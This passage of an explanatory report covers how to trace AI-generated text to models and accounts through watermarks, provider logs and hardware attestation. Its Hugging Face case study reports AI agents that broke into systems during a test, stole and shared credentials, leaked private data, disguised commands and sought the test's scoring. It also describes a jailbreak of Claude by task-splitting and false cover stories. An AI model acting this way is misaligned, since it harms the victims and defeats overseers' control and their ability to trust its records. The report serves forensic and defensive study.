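
The developer has to keep the original U secret, because anyone with both matrices could subtract one from the other to find ΔW. The method therefore does not suit models whose original weights are already public. Unlike the green-token count, the score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so the examiner has to set a threshold by measuring scores on texts like the disputed one.

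OpenStamp detected nearly all unaltered 200-token passages. After another model paraphrased the passages, OpenStamp detected 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, at a 1% false positive rate.

Changes to the model can reduce detection more than changes to the text. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found that fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text about the subject of the fine-tuning. They also tested GaussMark, an earlier scheme that adds noise to the weights. *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) report similar tests of their own schemes. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The base models and texts differ, so these rates can't be used to rank the schemes.

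| Change to the model | Scheme | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | OpenStamp | 100% |
| 8-bit quantization | MarkTune | 75% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, tested on news text | OpenStamp | 100% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, tested on answers to instructions | OpenStamp | 70% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | OpenMarkX | 17% |
| Half-and-half merge | MarkTune | 58% |
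| Half-and-half merge | GaussMark | about 34% |
| Half-and-half merge | OpenMarkX | 28% |

At 28% detection, a positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 28, but a negative one has a ratio of about 0.73 and barely changes the odds. Merging is common and need not be hostile. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. To help the watermark survive merging, they blend the model with its unmarked original at every training step and train the blend to carry the watermark. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method.

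### Watermarks that pass through training data

A model that learns from watermarked text can pick up a slight preference for the same green tokens. Researchers call this radioactivity. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test for a suspect model whose predictions the examiner can read:

1. Feed watermarked text to the suspect model.
2. At each position, record the token that it considers most likely to come next.
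3. Drop positions where the model could simply be copying a phrase from earlier in the text.
4. Count how many of the remaining predictions are on the green list.

If the model has never encountered the watermark, each prediction is green with probability γ. With γ = 0.25 and 10,000 predictions, the examiner expects 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of 43. A count of 2,700 or more (z ≥ 4.6) would occur by chance about twice in a million tests. The same preference in a 200-token passage would add only four green tokens (z = 0.65), so an ordinary detector would rarely mistake one short text from such a model for the teacher's.

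If the examiner can only query the model, the test needs about 1,000 queries, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). The effect also depends on how much of the training text carried the mark. *Asking Back* (Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi, 2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the text before training removed the signal but kept the knowledge, so a negative result does not rule out distillation.

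A test without a sound baseline can raise many false alarms. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that an older scheme based on synonyms raised false alarms in 76% to 80% of cases with five test queries, and in nearly all cases with 20. *Watermark Basins* (2026) controls for this by scoring the suspect against decoy keys as well as the real one, since a match that the decoys also produce is not evidence.

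A sound positive result shows that text with this watermark was in the training data, but not that the developer took it from the provider's service. Watermarked answers from Gemini and Claude now appear in essays and web pages, so a developer who collects web text may pick them up unknowingly. Estimating how much marked text was needed to produce the result can help distinguish the two cases, because a few stray pages are less likely to explain a strong signal.

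Image watermarks can also transfer from one model to another, so a positive result may point to a company whose model did not make the picture. *BitMark* (2025) reports that after researchers fine-tuned a second model of the same architecture on watermarked images, the detector flagged 99.7% of that model's own output. Earlier work had found no such transfer in latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed picture and decode it.

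### Ownership marks and output watermarks compared

| | Ownership mark | Output watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner tests | A running model | A text or picture |
| What the examiner needs | The secret prompts and a way to query the model | The item and a detector with the key |
| What a positive result supports | The answers come from the marked model or a descendant | The item comes from the marked model or a descendant, or from a model trained on its output |
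| What remains open | Whether this model produced the disputed item | Which copy produced it, and who ran that copy |

An ownership mark cannot show which model wrote a disputed essay, because the developer designed the secret answer not to appear in ordinary output. Nor does the mark prove that a service holds a stolen copy, since a reseller that forwards every query to the official provider would return the secret answers too.

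An output watermark can identify the open-weight model that wrote an essay but not who ran it, because thousands of people may run copies of the same model. Finding the watermark in a service's answers also doesn't prove that the service runs the marked model. It might have trained its own model on marked text or be passing on someone else's answers.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint a model with a watermark. The developer trains the model to watermark its output only in a secret domain, such as French. To check whether a suspect service uses the model, the developer asks it questions in French and tests the replies for the watermark. The watermark could also help trace a disputed French text, but an English text from the same model should carry no signal.

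## Using provider logs to get from a model to an account

A watermark or generator trace usually identifies only a model or a family of models, and millions of customers may use the same model with the same watermark key. Some watermarks carry a user identifier, but only the provider can match it to a user. Investigators therefore usually have to ask the provider to search its records.

A provider's stored outputs, or hashes of them, can connect a disputed item to an account. Account records (an email address, payment details, the keys that customers' software uses to log in) and network data (internet addresses and login times) can help connect the account to a person. Providers differ in how much of this they keep.

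### Looking up an item

The simplest search is for a stored output with the same cryptographic hash as the disputed file. False matches are practically impossible for a picture or a recording, but the search misses screenshots and recompressed copies because their hashes are different. It also misses a text if a word processor has changed the quotation marks. A short text can match too many accounts, since thousands of customers may have received the same one-line answer.

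A perceptual hash can still match a picture after small edits, but it also produces accidental matches. Suppose the hash has 64 bits and the provider accepts a stored picture if at most 8 bits differ. If unrelated pictures agreed on each bit half the time, the chance of an accidental match would be 2.8 in 10 billion per comparison. A search through 180 billion stored hashes, roughly the number of images and videos that Google has watermarked, would return about 50 accidental matches. Allowing only 4 differing bits cuts the expected number to about 0.007, but misses copies that someone has cropped or filtered. Hashes of real pictures also vary less than random bits. Two customers who ask for a red sports car on a white background may get pictures with nearly the same hash. A person therefore has to compare the candidates with the disputed item, which is possible only if the provider kept the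 pictures as well as the hashes.

For text, the provider can index every run of, say, eight consecutive words and count how many runs a disputed passage shares with each stored output. A passage of 150 words has 143 such runs. If someone has replaced one word in ten at random, about 43% of the runs survive, or roughly 62, which is far more than unrelated texts would share. If they have replaced one word in three, only about 6 survive, and translation removes them all. A search by meaning, which compares numerical summaries of the texts, can find paraphrases and translations, but it will also find essays that other students received for the same homework question.

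Whatever the method, the examiner should check whether the text was in the model's answer or in the user's prompt. Someone who receives a threatening letter and pastes it into a chatbot for a summary leaves the letter in the log without having generated it. If dates show that the letter was circulating before the log entry, the entry cannot be its origin.

### The ideal record

Searching a log raises the question of what the right answer would be if the log were perfect. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, start from a ledger, an append-only record of every prompt x and response u that a provider's model has ever handled. A rule R then decides which passages of each response count as attributable to the provider. For a disputed text y and a ledger of m exchanges,

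A(y) = 1 if y is in R(x₁, u₁) or R(x₂, u₂) or … or R(xₘ, uₘ), and 0 otherwise

This is an ideal attribution mechanism. It has no error rate, because A(y) defines the correct answer. The basic version accepts only exact passages. A robust version also accepts text close enough to one of them, such as text that differs in at most r places.

The rule R cannot accept everything in the ledger. A model will usually copy a text when told to, so any user could plant a page of *The Hobbit* in the ledger and make it "attributable" to the provider. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text fixed in advance almost never end up in the attributable set, even if users try to plant it. In effect, R has to reject passages that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt, which also excludes stock phrases.

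With this condition, the attributable sets of two providers that run the same open-weight model almost certainly do not overlap. No generator trace could distinguish the two providers, because their models are identical.

This definition concerns a provider's claim to own a text, which differs a little from what an investigator needs. If a user had the model copy out a libel, R would reject the passage, but the log would still show that the account had the libel that day.

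Song and Shahabi use the ideal mechanism to judge watermarks. A watermark is faithful if nobody with realistic computing power can find a text on which the detector disagrees with A(y), even after many queries to both the model and the detector. A false positive is a text that the detector accepts but the ledger does not, and a false negative is the reverse. Earlier researchers mostly required that a detector not flag text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi consider that too narrow, since people now read and reuse watermarked text all the time. They show that one family of pseudorandom codes meets their definition for an artificial model that produces 0 and 1 with equal probability. Ordinary language models are much more predictable, and Song and Shahabi analyse errors for those models separately.

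The definition also clarifies the earlier example in which someone changes five words of a watermarked passage to libel a real person. If the robust version allows five changes, the ideal mechanism also attributes the libel to the provider. By this standard the detector is correct, and the problem is the choice of r. An actual log would contain the original passage, so comparing it with the libel would reveal which five words had changed.

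### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that run commands on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It took five days to establish publicly who was responsible, and readers can follow most of the steps in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had broken in; the model was unknown |
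| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert led to an internal test of its models' hacking skills; nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both | Evidence from the two investigations matched |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It announced that its own models were responsible |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff used them to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials. They thought the agents' software resembled a security-research tool, but they could not tell whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. If it was open-weight, there might have been no provider to ask.

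The connection emerged while OpenAI was trying to clean up. Its staff had found a single account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1, where the agents had stored files, including credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal software-package server.

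The three matches are not equally strong evidence. In its report, OpenAI says only that the credentials made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is reasonable because the agents had found many credentials in public places, where another attacker could have found them too. The shared storage account is harder to explain by coincidence, and the hostname is harder still, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use it. An attacker could have planted the hostname to blame OpenAI, but OpenAI's own records showed its agents' activity. A company also has little to gain from falsely admitting to a break-in.

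While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from a hijacked computer outside its network. According to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, analysts matched these logs with the platform's own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The two companies' accounts of the attack are not fully independent, because OpenAI (2026) says it contributed to Hugging Face's review.

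OpenAI could also use its internal records to trace the attack past the provider to specific models. It attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller set of actions, including copying rows from a private dataset into a public one, to GPT-5.6 Sol. The victim had not identified either model from its own logs alone.

OpenAI had the records but did not read them in time. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 17 July, the company was asking about damage to its own data while its systems held the evidence that its agents were the attackers.

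### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

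They checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The check is useful because it compares two records that OpenAI supplied separately, but it cannot detect an agent that never used the board.

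Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions in its logs that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

But the investigators depended on OpenAI at almost every step:

- OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a broader set after the investigators pointed out the gaps.
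- They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they could not run the main model involved.
- OpenAI's own investigation, including how it reached its attribution, was out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, this removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

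The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it was running in a tool call. The cases found were small experiments and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion of logs but could not rule it out, partly because agents had gained administrator rights over the server before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They list this as a limitation.

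METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In the Hugging Face case the victim had half of the evidence. The public had much less evidence in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The company detected the activity in mid-September and over the next ten days mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

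Here the provider knew the model from the start and worked from there to the people using it, a task that logs suit well. The attackers had split their work into small jobs that each looked harmless, and had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Anyone who saw only one request could easily have believed them, but the provider could compare requests across sessions and accounts.

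The logs can establish what the accounts did with Claude, but attributing that activity to a government's hackers takes further evidence, which Anthropic did not publish. Its report describes the victims only by type and gives no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses or hashes of malicious files, that let other defenders look for the same attacker. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission, and CyberScoop reports his complaint that the report left little room for outside validation. Anthropic stated "high confidence" in its attribution (quoted in The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*), but readers cannot convert that into a likelihood ratio without the evidence.

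Anthropic may have had good reasons for its silence, since attackers can also learn from published indicators what to change. The attribution could well be right, but outsiders have to rely on the company's reputation, whereas two companies with different interests reached the Hugging Face finding from separate evidence. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives a little more detail on another group, GTG-20006. It includes one operator's online handle, which outsiders can look for elsewhere, and says that the attribution is consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard.

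### When the accused party keeps the log

A provider's admission that its records match a disputed picture is strong evidence, but a denial is much weaker because outsiders cannot see whether the search was thorough or whether somebody had deleted an entry.

A provider can make later deletion visible by chaining its log. Each entry receives a hash that also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

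If the provider publishes the latest hash every day or deposits it with a third party, altering an old entry would change every later hash, and the log would no longer match the published or deposited ones. This makes an ordinary log more like the append-only ledger of the ideal mechanism, and it would also help against agents that tamper with their own records. Publishing the hashes does not show that the provider logged everything, which is one reason to have hardware sign outputs as the machine produces them.

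Often the records no longer exist. Song and Shahabi give three reasons why a complete ledger is impractical. First, a leak would expose users' private conversations, and storing those conversations creates duties under data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Second, some business services, including ChatGPT Enterprise, offer "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store prompts or responses. Third, a ledger that the public could query would need constant updating and sharing. Storing only hashes reduces the privacy problem but does not remove it, because anyone with the hashes can still test guesses at a short text.

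A failed search is stronger evidence that a provider did not make an item when the provider keeps its outputs for longer. Suppose a search finds 80% of the outputs still in the records, and there is an even chance that the provider would already have deleted the item. If the provider made the item, the search would miss it 60% of the time. After a failed search, an investigator who began at even odds would still put the probability that the provider made it at about 38%. If other evidence places the item within the retention period, the same result lowers the probability to about 17%. An investigator should therefore ask the provider on the first day to preserve its records, before arguing about access to them.

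Searches also affect people who have nothing to do with the case. If a perceptual hash search returns 50 candidates, at least 49 are other customers' pictures, and someone has to look at them to check for a match. The provider can limit the intrusion by comparing the candidates itself and handing over only a confirmed match, but the other side then has to trust that comparison.

### From the account to the person, and models without a log

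Tracing content to an account narrows the source to whoever had the account's password or key at the time. Families and offices share accounts, and one key inside a company's app may serve all the company's customers. A reseller of access to GPT-5 or Gemini would appear in the model provider's log as a single customer, so the next step is to ask the reseller for its records. An internet address may belong to a whole university or to a service that hides its users' location.

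Stolen accounts are worse because they point to a particular innocent person. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with each other. They also used an Organization 1 customer's storage account and hijacked an application belonging to another company's customer as a base for the attack. An investigator who stopped at the account names would have accused the people whose credentials had leaked. Login times and addresses that don't fit the owner's habits, or a sudden change in what the account is used for, can reveal the theft.

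When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a log. The machine may still hold the model's files, saved prompts or the output, and if the person rented computing power instead, the rental company may have billing records. Investigators need to find the machine first, usually through payments, phone records and network searches, the same kinds of evidence that led to the people behind the fake recordings in New Hampshire and Baltimore County.

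## Proving what a computer generated with hardware attestation

A provider can chain its log entries with hashes so that nobody can later delete one unnoticed, but outsiders still have to trust that the entries were true when the provider wrote them. Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. A chip signs a statement about the software that ran on it, using a key that the machine's operator should not be able to reach. The statement can include a hash of the software's output, so anyone can check the output against it without asking the provider to search its records.

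### How a chip produces a receipt

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's software. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip has a similar mode, so large language models can also run in isolation.

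Remote attestation is the procedure by which a TEE shows someone elsewhere which software it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, extend it to the answers of language models. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. At launch, the chip computes a hash of the software it is loading. This hash is the measurement.
2. The software loads the model and hashes its weights.
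3. A user sends a prompt with a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The model answers, and the software hashes the prompt and the answer.
5. The chip signs the measurement, the hashes and the nonce with its private key.

receipt = Sign(chip's key; measurement, H(weights), H(prompt), H(answer), nonce)

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the first three of the following checks for whoever receives an attestation. A receipt for an output also needs the fourth.

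1. The signature verifies under a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches a reference value that the verifier trusts. If the source code is public, the verifier can build the program and compute this value.
3. The nonce is the one the user sent, so the operator is not replaying an old statement.
4. The hash of the text in hand matches the one in the receipt.

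Suppose the answer was "hello" and a forger capitalises the first letter. The answer's hash under SHA-256, a common hash function, changes from 2cf24dba… to 185f8db3…, so the fourth check fails. If the forger writes the new hash into the receipt, the signature is no longer valid. If the forger runs a modified program that signs anything it receives, the measurement changes and the second check fails.

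Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether verification detects tampering in a working system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Verification caught the tampering in all 100 trials with a modified answer, all 100 with a modified attestation and all ten with a modified line of code.

This strictness is awkward for investigators because the receipt is useful only if they have an exact copy of the original text. Searching a provider's log by cryptographic hash has the same limitation.

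The nonce is also of limited use to an investigator. It shows that the attestation is fresh only to the person who chose the nonce, and an investigator usually arrives months later. To establish when the model produced the text, the investigator needs a trusted timestamp, like the one in a Content Credential.

A receipt identifies the software that ran, but it may not identify the company that ran it, because anyone can run an open-weight model. To link receipts to itself, a provider must add its own signature or register its chips. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot compute the hash of its weights. They can tell that two receipts with the same hash come from the same model, but they must rely on the provider to tell them which product uses it.

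A user can get a genuine receipt for their own text by having the model copy it, just as they can get a genuine log entry. An examiner should therefore ask for the prompt and check it against the receipt. If the software hashes the prompt and answer together, nobody can verify the answer without seeing the prompt. Separate hashes let a user disclose one and withhold the other, which is better for privacy but makes this kind of copying easier to hide.

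### One signature for a million answers

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the chip's signed statement took about 98 milliseconds to produce. A million of them would take one machine about 27 hours. Duddu and He avoid this with a hash tree, which lets one signature cover many outputs. With four answers A, B, C and D, the software computes

L_A = H(A), L_B = H(B), L_C = H(C), L_D = H(D)
N₁ = H(L_A, L_B), N₂ = H(L_C, L_D)
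root = H(N₁, N₂)

The chip signs only the root. The person who received answer C also receives L_D and N₁. To check the answer, they compute L_C from the text, combine it with L_D to get N₂, combine that with N₁, and compare the result with the signed root. Changing one character of C changes L_C, N₂ and the recomputed root, which then no longer matches the signed one.

Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 answers, so 20 hashes can prove that any one of a million answers is included under the signed root. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes. The proof for one answer in a batch of a billion would need 30 hashes.

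The accompanying hashes are computed from other customers' answers, so someone could guess a short answer and check the guess against them. To prevent this, Duddu and He mix a random value into each of the bottom hashes. These hashes can also include a user's nonce, which shows that the chip signed the root after the user sent the request.

Batching delays the receipt because the chip cannot sign the root until the batch is complete. A provider could return the answer immediately and the receipt a minute later. Duddu and He also describe a quicker alternative, where the software creates an ordinary signing key inside the TEE. The chip attests to that key once, and the software then uses it to sign each answer.

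### What a valid receipt does and does not prove

Ordinary attestation establishes which program the chip loaded when the TEE launched, but what happens afterwards may differ. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used machine-learning libraries have flaws that let an attacker replace the weights after measurement or interfere with the running program.

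A machine may host both a large and a small model, with a router that decides which one answers each request. The measurement covers both models, so an attacker who manipulates the router can make the small model answer without changing the measurement.

Their system, EVOLVE, aims to prove that a particular run produced a particular output:

1. Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that nearly all its memory writes, and every jump whose target is not fixed in advance, pass through a small monitor inside the TEE.
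2. When a request arrives, the monitor records which model the user asked for and stores the input.
3. During the run, it blocks any attempt by code outside that model to write to the output, and records the violation.
4. At the end, the chip signs a report with the input, the output and four flags, which show that the run started, that it finished, and that there was no forbidden write and no forbidden jump.

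A verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1. If the smaller of the two models above wrote the answer, a flag would be 0 and the verifier would reject it.

EVOLVE has so far run only decision trees and small neural networks, the largest being 29 megabytes. It works on the main processor and cannot monitor what a graphics chip writes to memory, so applying it to a commercial language model would take further research. It also does not address physical attacks. Earlier systems that Chantasantitam and colleagues cite, such as PAL\*M, cover large generative models on graphics chips but lack this check on the individual run.

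*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar proof for microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and appliances. The proof also covers how the software read its input from the sensor, which is close to what a camera needs when it signs a picture.

Neither kind of proof shows that the program is safe or its output true. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a chatbot's answer passed through a particular open-source guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful or false answers. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and write answers that get past it, and every receipt will still be valid.

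Their experiment also shows why an examiner has to read the measured code before naming a model. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's ordinary interface, so the model ran outside the TEE. The receipt could prove that the code inside the TEE called that service and filtered the reply, but an examiner would have to trust the service that GPT-5.1 wrote the reply.

### Measured overheads

The available figures measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems.

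| System | Measured overhead | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in a TEE, from earlier benchmarks cited by Duddu and He | Under 7% | Running the model inside a TEE instead of outside, without receipts |
| Jin and colleagues' chatbot | 25% to 38% longer, plus about 98 milliseconds per attestation | The chatbot and its filter in an Amazon TEE, with the models running elsewhere |
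| EVOLVE, decision trees | 1.07 times the baseline on average | The same model in a TEE without the monitor |
| EVOLVE, small neural networks | 2.13 times the baseline on average | The same |
| VECODI | 0.07% longer | Inference on a microcontroller |

Jin and colleagues attribute most of their delay to encryption and to the extra steps network traffic takes to enter and leave the TEE. Checking a receipt took about 5 milliseconds. Their machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest that could run the chatbot without a TEE, mainly because the whole protected system has to fit in memory. That 18-fold difference would matter to a hobbyist, but it is a poor guide to the added cost for a company that already rents large servers for its models.

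EVOLVE's monitor adds about half a microsecond to each write it checks, so it slows networks proportionally less when they do more arithmetic between writes. With the monitor, the largest networks tested took 1.19 to 1.31 times as long to run, and some much smaller ones took more than six times as long. The trend is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it continues up to the size of a language model.

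### Why a missing receipt means little

A valid receipt can show that a model produced a text, but a missing receipt is almost no evidence that a model didn't. Like a Content Credential, the receipt is not carried along when somebody copies an answer into an email, and the text's hash can't be used to find it unless somebody has kept a searchable record. The sender may also have used a machine that never issues receipts, such as a home computer running an open-weight model or a different set of the provider's servers.

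If, hypothetically, 5% of a provider's texts arrive with their receipts, a missing receipt would lower the probability that the provider made the text only from 50% to about 49%. For the same reason, a provider cannot use attestation to prove that its model did not write something.

A missing receipt is informative when someone had a duty to keep it. Bicakci proposes that agencies using a language model to help score grant applications keep a signed record for each application. The record would contain hashes of the original application and the cleaned-up version the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the result. If an applicant appeals and the agency cannot produce the record, an auditor has good reason to ask why.

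Receipts are therefore most useful to people who want others to believe them. A customer who relied on a chatbot's bad advice could use a receipt to prove that the company's system gave it. Receipts are less useful for tracing propaganda, because a propagandist has good reason to discard them.

### When an ordinary signature is enough

The customer in that example may not need special hardware. If the provider signs each answer with its own key, the signature ties the company to the answer. Hardware becomes necessary when the customer needs to know which model ran and the provider might lie about it.

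*AEX* (2026) proposes ordinary signed receipts of this kind for model interfaces, covering both the request and the answer. If an intermediary changes either one, it adds a signed record of the change, so a reader can trace the delivered answer back to its source. Such receipts would have made it harder for the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study to substitute cheaper models unnoticed, if customers had insisted on receipts from the original provider. But the signature is still valid if a company signs the wrong model name, as it was when the phone company attested to the false caller ID.

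*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on checking bills for language-model services, combines the two approaches. The provider signs a receipt for every call. A TEE can support the receipt immediately, or an auditor can later demand a proof of calls they choose. In the second case, the provider must commit to its record before it learns which calls the auditor will pick, so it cannot correct the records of only those calls.

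### Forged attestations since 2025

All of this assumes that nobody can extract the chip's key or make the chip sign a false measurement. Researchers have done both.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The researchers said they extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). They could also use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE protection. The attack needs physical access to the server and, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, equipment costing about $1,000. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company planned to issue mitigations.

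Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, required no physical access and succeeded every time. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud host could read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, so that a modified system passed as a trusted one. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors.

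The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used a device costing less than $200 to overwrite the launch measurement on an up-to-date Intel TDX system. An attacker's virtual machine could then pass the attestation check as if it were the approved one. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but said that physical attacks fall outside their threat models. It adds that a simple software patch is not feasible.

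| Attack | Access needed | Consequence for receipts | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical | Stolen keys can sign false statements | Advisories, no planned mitigations |
| Fabricked | Control of the server's software | Forged reports on AMD servers | Firmware updates |
| DDRop | Control of the software and brief physical access | False measurement on Intel TDX | Outside the threat model |

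The vendors' position makes sense for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring to an investigator deciding whether to believe a receipt from the company that owns the machine, because that company has full physical access to it and may have a motive to cheat.

As with a watermark, the chance of forgery limits how strong a receipt is as evidence. If 5% of the provider's texts come with a receipt, as in the invented example above, and one in 1,000 texts from elsewhere comes with a forged one, the likelihood ratio of a receipt is 0.05/0.001 = 50, far weaker evidence than people tend to expect from a cryptographic signature.

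An examiner should find out who had access to the machine. Attestation reports normally include the firmware version, so a verifier can reject reports from AMD servers that lack the updates against the Fabricked attack. Checking the firmware version does not help against attacks that work on fully updated machines.

Another weakness affects the connection to a TEE. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported that an attacker could divert an attested connection, so that a customer checks a genuine machine but sends data to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A receipt that includes the hash of the answer should be less vulnerable to this attack, since the compromised machine could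 not get a genuine chip to sign its answer. But someone who checked only the connection cannot be sure which machine answered.

### Re-running the model and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who does not trust the chip can re-run the model on the recorded prompt and compare the answers. This costs one additional run for each answer checked, and a sample is often enough. If a provider substituted a cheaper model for a share q of its answers, the probability that n randomly chosen checks include at least one of them is

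1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of answers were substituted, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the provider served ten thousand answers or ten billion. The audit works only if the provider committed to its records beforehand and the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the model. It also provides little evidence about a particular disputed text unless that text is in the sample.

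Language models usually choose their words at random, so a third party cannot re-run the model on the recorded input and expect the same output, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes. The third party can instead compute how probable the recorded answer is under the claimed model, as when attributing unmarked text, or rely on a signed receipt, which remains valid however the model chose its words. The paper demonstrates such a receipt only on an emulated security chip, so it shows that the protocol works but not that real hardware would protect it.

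A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation followed the stated steps. A verifier can check it without trusting a chip, repeating the computation, or seeing the model or the inputs. Attacking a processor's memory would not help anyone forge one. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work in which proving the training of a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. At that rate, one minute of training would need about 9 to 70 hours of proving.

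According to Duddu and He, cryptographic methods for running generative models take hundreds of seconds per token. Some of these methods also hide the user's input, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a proof alone would take. At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than five and a half hours. Bicakci considers cryptographic proofs a medium- to long-term option for models with tens of billions of parameters.

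| Method | Added computation | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A few per cent for language models, plus the signatures | The chipmaker, and that nobody has broken this chip |
| Re-running a sample | One run for each answer checked | The provider's committed records and the auditor's copy of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hundreds or thousands of times the original work, even for simple models | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

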